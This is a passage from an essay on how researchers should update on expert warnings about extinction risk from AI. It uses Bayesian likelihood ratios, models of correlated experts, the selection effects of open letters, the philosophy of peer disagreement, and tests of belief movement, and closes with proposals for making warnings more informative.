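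Experimenters could randomly assign participants to five groups. Three groups would read the argument, one with the senior researcher's name on it, one with the junior researcher's name and one with no name. The fourth would see only the senior researcher's risk estimate, and the fifth would see nothing. Everyone would then estimate the chance of serious harm from this failure by a fixed date.

Suppose 38% of the group that saw nothing put the risk at 10% or higher. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 48% in another group, the organisers would need about

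16 × 0.43 × 0.57 / 0.10² ≈ 390 people

in each group, or nearly 2,000 in total. AI Impacts recruited 2,778 in 2023, so this is feasible, though expensive. If the argument raised estimates equally under all three conditions, the name would not matter much. If the senior researcher's bare number raised them just as far as the argument did under the same name, deference alone could explain the rise.

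The same study could measure how much people shade their answers when they expect them to be made public. Participants would first agree that their estimates might be published under their names. Before anyone answered, the organisers would tell a random half that their estimates would be published this way and promise the other half anonymity. People who are very afraid of publicity would refuse to take part, so the difference between the halves would probably understate how much people shade their answers. Three months later, the organisers could reveal the argument's author to all participants and ask for their estimates again, to see whether a famous name still affects people who have already given an answer.

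## How far a warning should move a well-informed colleague

The experiments on famous names measure how far a name moves people, but not how far it should. Probability theory can partly answer that. A researcher still has to judge the person giving the warning herself, but the theory shows which judgements matter and how much.

### One warning

Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5%, and a colleague whose opinion she did not know publishes a warning. She thinks there was a 40% chance that he would do this if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

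new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Doubling them gives 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%.

Only the ratio matters, so someone who rarely warns can be more convincing than someone who often does. The chances in this table are made-up examples, and the researcher starts at 5% each time:

| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
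|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who warns about most new technologies | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 5.6% |
| The colleague above | 40% | 20% | 2 | 9.5% |
| Someone who has seen unpublished test results | 50% | 10% | 5 | 20.8% |
| An employee who would lose her job | 10% | 1% | 10 | 34.5% |

Having something to lose makes a warning more convincing only if it deters unconvinced people more than convinced ones. If a threat of dismissal halved both of the colleague's chances, to 20% and 10%, the ratio would still be 2. Silence from people with a lot to lose is weak evidence of safety. If the employee in the last row says nothing, the researcher should lower their estimate only from 5% to 4.6%.

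A warning's likelihood ratio is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. The ratio is lower when the speaker has another motive to warn. People who suspected Evan Hubinger of marketing Anthropic thought he might have said the same thing even if there were no danger. The ratio is close to 1 when everybody already knows what the speaker thinks, as with Hinton's signature in October 2025.

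In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI researchers do the same, they will give too much weight to another signature from someone who often warns and too little to an insider who gives up a job to speak.

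### Ten warnings

Suppose ten colleagues warn her, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If they reached their conclusions independently, she can double her odds ten times, to 1,024 to 19, or about 98%. If nine of them are repeating the first one's argument, she learns nothing from those nine and should stay at 9.5%.

Kelly (2011) writes in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that almost all philosophers of his generation who had trained at Oxford thought some statements were true purely because of what their words mean, while most who had trained at Harvard did not. Kelly points out that a student who believes what her teacher believes may well be more reliable for it. But her belief doesn't add to the evidence the teacher's belief already provides.

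Most groups are somewhere between full independence and pure repetition. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of overlapping sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose n equally good experts estimate some quantity, and ρ measures how closely any two experts' errors go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If v is the average squared error of one expert, the average squared error of the group's mean is

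v × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For m fully independent experts it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With ten experts and a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Counting the ten warnings as 1.6, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the researcher's estimate from 5% to about 13.5%. This is only a rough illustration, because the formula is for numerical estimates and signing a letter is a yes-or-no choice.

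| Correlation between errors | Ten warnings are worth | New estimate | A thousand are worth | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 98% | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 38% | 5.0 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.5% | 1.7 | 14.3% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 10.9% | 1.2 | 11.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 9.5% | 1 | 9.5% |

The effective number of experts behind a statement can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, however many sign it. Two experts with unrelated errors therefore provide more information than a thousand whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. Clemen and Winkler describe such limits as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising that one more correlated expert usually adds so little.

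The figure of 0.6 comes from *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, in which Broomell and Budescu describe a study of thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine. Each forecast the magazine's advertising sales from the same five facts. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But these figures compare whole forecasts, and good forecasters agree partly because they are right, so their errors are probably less correlated than their forecasts. Nobody can calculate how correlated the errors are in forecasts of extinction, since nobody knows the right answer.

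Experts' judgments overlap because they read the same data, learn the same methods and talk to each other. In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, the most important factor in this overlap is how far the pieces of evidence point the same way. Careless mistakes make experts agree less, so disagreement doesn't prove that people are thinking independently. It helps to consult people who would notice different problems. David Relman took the argument about mirror bacteria to immunologists, ecologists and other microbiologists, and their failure to find a flaw was stronger evidence than the same failure by an equal number of immunologists would have been.

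### The people who did not sign

These calculations assume that the researcher would have heard from all ten colleagues whatever they thought, but a letter lists only the people who agreed. Suppose each person invited to sign has a 40% chance of signing if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't, and they decide independently. Each signature doubles her odds that the danger is real, and each refusal multiplies them by 60/80, or 0.75.

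If ten people sign and nobody else was invited, she should again go to 98%. If the organisers invited 30 people, the 20 refusals should lower that to about 15%. With 34 invitations, she should stay at about 5%. With 50, she should drop to 0.05%, because ten signatures out of 50 are what she would expect if there were no danger.

In practice the swings would be smaller, because the people who decline also share information and influence each other, and some of them may agree with the warning. Organisers can also keep sending invitations until they reach an impressive total, and then the length of the list mostly reflects their persistence. Readers of the AI letters couldn't correct for any of this without knowing how many people declined. The stable median in the AI Impacts surveys therefore doesn't suggest that researchers were unreasonable, especially if most of them already knew who was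 worried and why.

### Combining 5% and 50%

Geoffrey Irving gave a number, 50%, which tells the researcher more than a signature would. Once she has made sure that they are answering the same question, she can combine his estimate with her own in several ways:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the probabilities | (5% + 50%) / 2 | 27.5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds, equal weight | √(1/19 × 1) = 0.229 | 18.7% |
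| Geometric mean of the odds, one-fifth weight on Irving | (1/19)^0.8 × 1^0.2 = 0.095 | 8.7% |

The plain average makes sense if she thinks one of them has the right figure and both are equally likely to be right. But the higher number largely determines the average. If her own estimate had been 0.001%, the average would still be 25%, while the geometric mean would be 0.3%. The geometric mean suits two people who have looked at the same evidence and may each have judged it to be several times stronger or weaker than it is.

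Giving Irving a smaller weight makes sense if her 5% already accounts for other people's views, including some researchers' estimates of 50%. She may also have heard of Irving's estimate only because high estimates attract reporters. The exact weight is a matter of judgement and makes a big difference. Doubling it to two-fifths would raise the result to 14.6%.

All three methods go wrong if the two people have different evidence. Suppose both started at 5%. She then ran an experiment that raised her estimate to 10%, while he saw unpublished results that raised his to 50%. Her evidence multiplied the odds by 2.1 and his by 19. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, somebody who has both should multiply the starting odds by both numbers, which gives a probability of 68%. No average of their estimates could produce that, because it is higher than either one.

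Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a rule for such cases. In his example, a weather forecaster whose judgement you trust completely puts the chance of rain at 5%, but she doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. Under his rule, you should believe what she would believe if she knew. Elga calls an adviser you can trust in this way a guru, and thinks gurus are rare. To apply the rule to Irving, the researcher would need to know how much of his 50% comes from things the researcher hasn't seen, and asking him would help more than choosing a better formula.

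### Should equals meet in the middle?

Philosophers have mostly discussed a simpler case, in which two people, called epistemic peers, have the same evidence and neither has reason to think she is the better judge. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who often split restaurant bills in their heads and are equally reliable. One evening, one calculates that each share is $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each friend should now consider the two answers about equally likely. Similarly, he says that if two weather forecasters with equally good records give a 55% and a 45% chance of rain, each should move towards the other's estimate.

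Elga agrees and defends what he calls the equal weight view. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and nobody tells you who won. If you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own answer every time you disagreed, you would end up sure that you were the better judge. Elga considers this absurd, because your only evidence would be that the two of you had disagreed.

Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they average their estimates, both end up at 80%, which on the equal weight view is now the reasonable estimate. Kelly argues instead for what he calls the total evidence view, on which people should respond to both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently. Someone who read the evidence correctly should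 then move less than someone who misread it.

Kelly also thinks that people should give a peer's opinion some weight even when they themselves are right. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture, shows the proof to her colleagues one by one, and hears from each that it is wrong. The proof is correct, but she should still become less certain, because she knows that she makes mistakes. Kelly replies to Elga's horse-race example that how far people should trust themselves depends on how good the evidence is in each case, so his view does not tell them to trust themselves 70% of the time.

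Both people may also be reasonable even if neither changes their estimate. Kelly is inclined to think this can happen, at least when the difference is small. Christensen answers with the example of two doctors who share all the evidence but weigh it differently. The first puts the probability of a diagnosis at 65%, and the second puts it at 35%. If the first doctor's diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment, it would be wrong for him to order it while admitting that his colleague's view is just as well supported. Researchers who disagree about AI also have to make recommendations while weighing arguments and historical trends differently.

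According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, later philosophers have mostly criticised the view that peers should move a long way towards each other. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many competent philosophers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who follows it should lose confidence in it. This is a problem for its defenders, but it doesn't show how peers should respond to disagreement instead.

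Kelly's view is more accurate about what makes a belief reasonable, but harder to apply. The researcher at 5% should move less than halfway towards Irving if she read the evidence correctly and more than halfway if he did, but she can't easily tell which of them did. The equal weight view is easier to follow, but only if she can decide that they are peers.

The two sides also differ less when many people have spoken. Elga accepts that 99 independent peers should overwhelm a person's own assessment, and Kelly agrees that enough of them can make the original evidence almost irrelevant. Whichever philosopher is right, the weight of a letter with a thousand signatures therefore depends mainly on how independent the signatories are.

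### Who counts as a peer?

Elga thinks people can give less than equal weight to the views of someone clever and well informed. He imagines Ann and Beth, two friends who disagree about abortion. They have also talked about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these. So before they discuss abortion, Ann already expects Beth to be wrong about it and doesn't count her as a peer on that question.

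Similarly, a sceptic about AI risk may think Irving is wrong about how fast AI will improve, how machines pursue goals and how far to trust arguments with many steps. She can then discount his 50% estimate without thinking him foolish. It is harder for her to dismiss someone who agrees with her about all these things but has become alarmed. That may be why participants in the 2023 debate on AI risk expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds.

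Elga argues that his rule requires political or scientific allies, who don't agree about everything, to defer to each other much more than they do. This is his reply to the worry that the rule lets people listen only to those who already agree with them. But he thinks that disagreements about hotly disputed matters usually go deep, as Ann and Beth's does, so Ann has no neutral basis for judging Beth. He considers using Beth's record in other fields, such as mathematics, but the two women also disagree about whether that record is evidence about her ethical judgment.

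Superforecasters and AI experts did about equally well on the short-term questions in the 2022 tournament, which is a reason for each group to treat the other as peers. But a superforecaster may think success on short-term questions carries over to forecasts about 2100, while an AI expert may think technical knowledge matters more. Both groups could therefore have been reasonable, by their own standards, to change their forecasts only slightly during the tournament, though this doesn't make both groups right.

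### When she already understands the argument

When a researcher has read an argument and understood every step, its author may seem not to matter. If she knows only that Hinton is worried, his expertise is her evidence that he has good reasons. Once she can check those reasons herself, she no longer needs to guess at their quality from his record. If she raised her risk estimate when she learned of his concern, and then raised it again by the full amount his argument would justify on its own, she would be counting the same evidence twice.

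This principle has limits, because people can be wrong about what they have understood. Kelly's mathematician understood her proof perfectly and still had reason to take her colleagues seriously. Most arguments about AI are much less certain than a proof. Suppose an argument has five steps and the researcher gives each a 90% chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are. The argument has a 59% chance of holding. If an expert she trusts checks every step and raises her confidence in each to 95%, that chance rises to 77%, although she hasn't read anything new.

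An expert may also know the best objections and still accept the argument. A reader who has seen only the case for concern can't tell how well it would hold up against good objections, so the expert's opinion gives her indirect information about evidence she hasn't seen. Some premises also depend on experience that is hard to write down. Authority should therefore add least when an argument is short, rests on public evidence, and has already been examined by critics. The argument that AI could cause extinction doesn't fully meet those conditions, but many researchers have now read the main arguments on both sides, and one more famous supporter should move them very little.

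### Are people changing their minds too much?

Economists can check whether people revise their beliefs sensibly without knowing how strong the evidence was. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should also be becoming more certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in her probability, p. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when she is sure. If she follows Bayes' rule, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

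Their example is someone who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, she goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, and her total movement is 1/16 + 4/16, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 3/16. By the end she is certain, so her uncertainty has also fallen by 3/16.

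Suppose a panel member puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, raises it to 25% after an open letter, and is back at 5% a year later. Her movement is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Her uncertainty starts and ends at 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so it hasn't fallen. She has also moved more than the 0.0475 that someone who starts at 5% should move, on average, by the time they know the answer.

One swing is not enough to show that she overreacted, though it looks that way. She might have learned something alarming from the letter and later seen good evidence against it. Because her future estimates have to average 5%, she has at most a one-in-five chance of reaching 25%. Her chance of reaching 25% and then falling back to 5% is at most about 16%, which is unusual but far from impossible. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their test only when total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take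 38 such swings.

The test also has to follow individuals rather than a panel's median, which can change when members leave. Unreliable answers can also create movement, for example if people pick a number almost at random each time.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, their estimates moved 20% more than they should have. Prices in sports betting markets moved by about the right amount. Too much movement can mean that people overreact to news or forget what they knew before. Too little can mean that they underreact or, as Karger and colleagues suspect of participants in the 2022 tournament, interpret new evidence to fit what they already think.

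The test can't show that any one person is stubborn. If a sceptic goes from 0.10% to 0.12%, both her movement and the change in her uncertainty are tiny, and she might have learned very little. An analyst would need many questions on which forecasters became confident, to see whether their estimates moved too little along the way. Questions about AI that will have answers within a year or two would be more useful than questions about 2100.

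### How much researchers should hear from each other

A field can have reasons to limit deference that an individual researcher doesn't have. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer models of scientists who choose between two methods, such as an established drug and a new one of unknown quality. Each scientist learns from her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. If they all see every result, a few unlucky early trials can turn the whole field against a new drug that is better, and nobody tests it again to discover the mistake. If each scientist is connected to fewer colleagues, their opinions can stay diverse, and some may keep testing the new drug for long enough to find out that it works.

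*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) replies that this benefit of reduced communication does not hold up when the models' assumptions change. Bad luck misleads people less often when they have more evidence. Suppose a new drug works for 60% of patients and the old one for 50%. If ten patients take the new drug, it will help fewer than five of them about one time in six. If 100 take it, it will help fewer than 50 less than 2% of the time. Once the evidence is good enough, isolation mostly prevents scientists from learning what others have found. A preprint of the paper calls reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities.

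Evidence about extinction is scarce, so the question resembles the cases where isolating researchers from one another might help. But the scientists in Zollman's model share experimental results, while a researcher who signs a letter mainly shares an opinion. A field can share its results freely and still ask people to form their own opinions before hearing anyone else's, which should keep most of the diversity without hiding evidence.

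The models also suggest a risk in stopping research because of a warning. If every biologist gives up work on mirror molecules, nobody will produce the evidence that could show the warning was exaggerated. Some experiments are too dangerous to run even to get that evidence, but a field that stops them should make sure somebody carries on with safer tests, like the NIH team's work with polyoma DNA.

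### Making warnings more useful

Researchers could write down their own risk estimate, with the date and a reason, before they read anyone else's. This takes a few minutes and keeps a copied opinion from passing as an independent one. They also won't have to rely on memory to say whether a warning moved them. When a new letter comes out, they could read the argument before looking at who signed it.

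People who give a risk estimate should say what it is based on. Suppose an employee of an AI company says that her estimate is 20%, but would be 8% if she knew only what is public. Moving from 8% to 20% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.9. A colleague at 5% who trusts her can apply that ratio to his own odds, which raises his estimate to about 13%. He doesn't have to adopt her view of the public evidence, and she doesn't have to reveal what she has seen. If both of her figures were 20%, he would know that she had no private information and could concentrate on her arguments.

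Organisers of open letters could report how many researchers they invited and how many signed, declined or did not reply. They could also publish short statements from people who declined, anonymously if necessary. Panels could show every answer alongside the median. An organiser who mainly wants to pressure politicians has little reason to publicise refusals, so colleagues would have good grounds to take a letter more seriously if it reported them.
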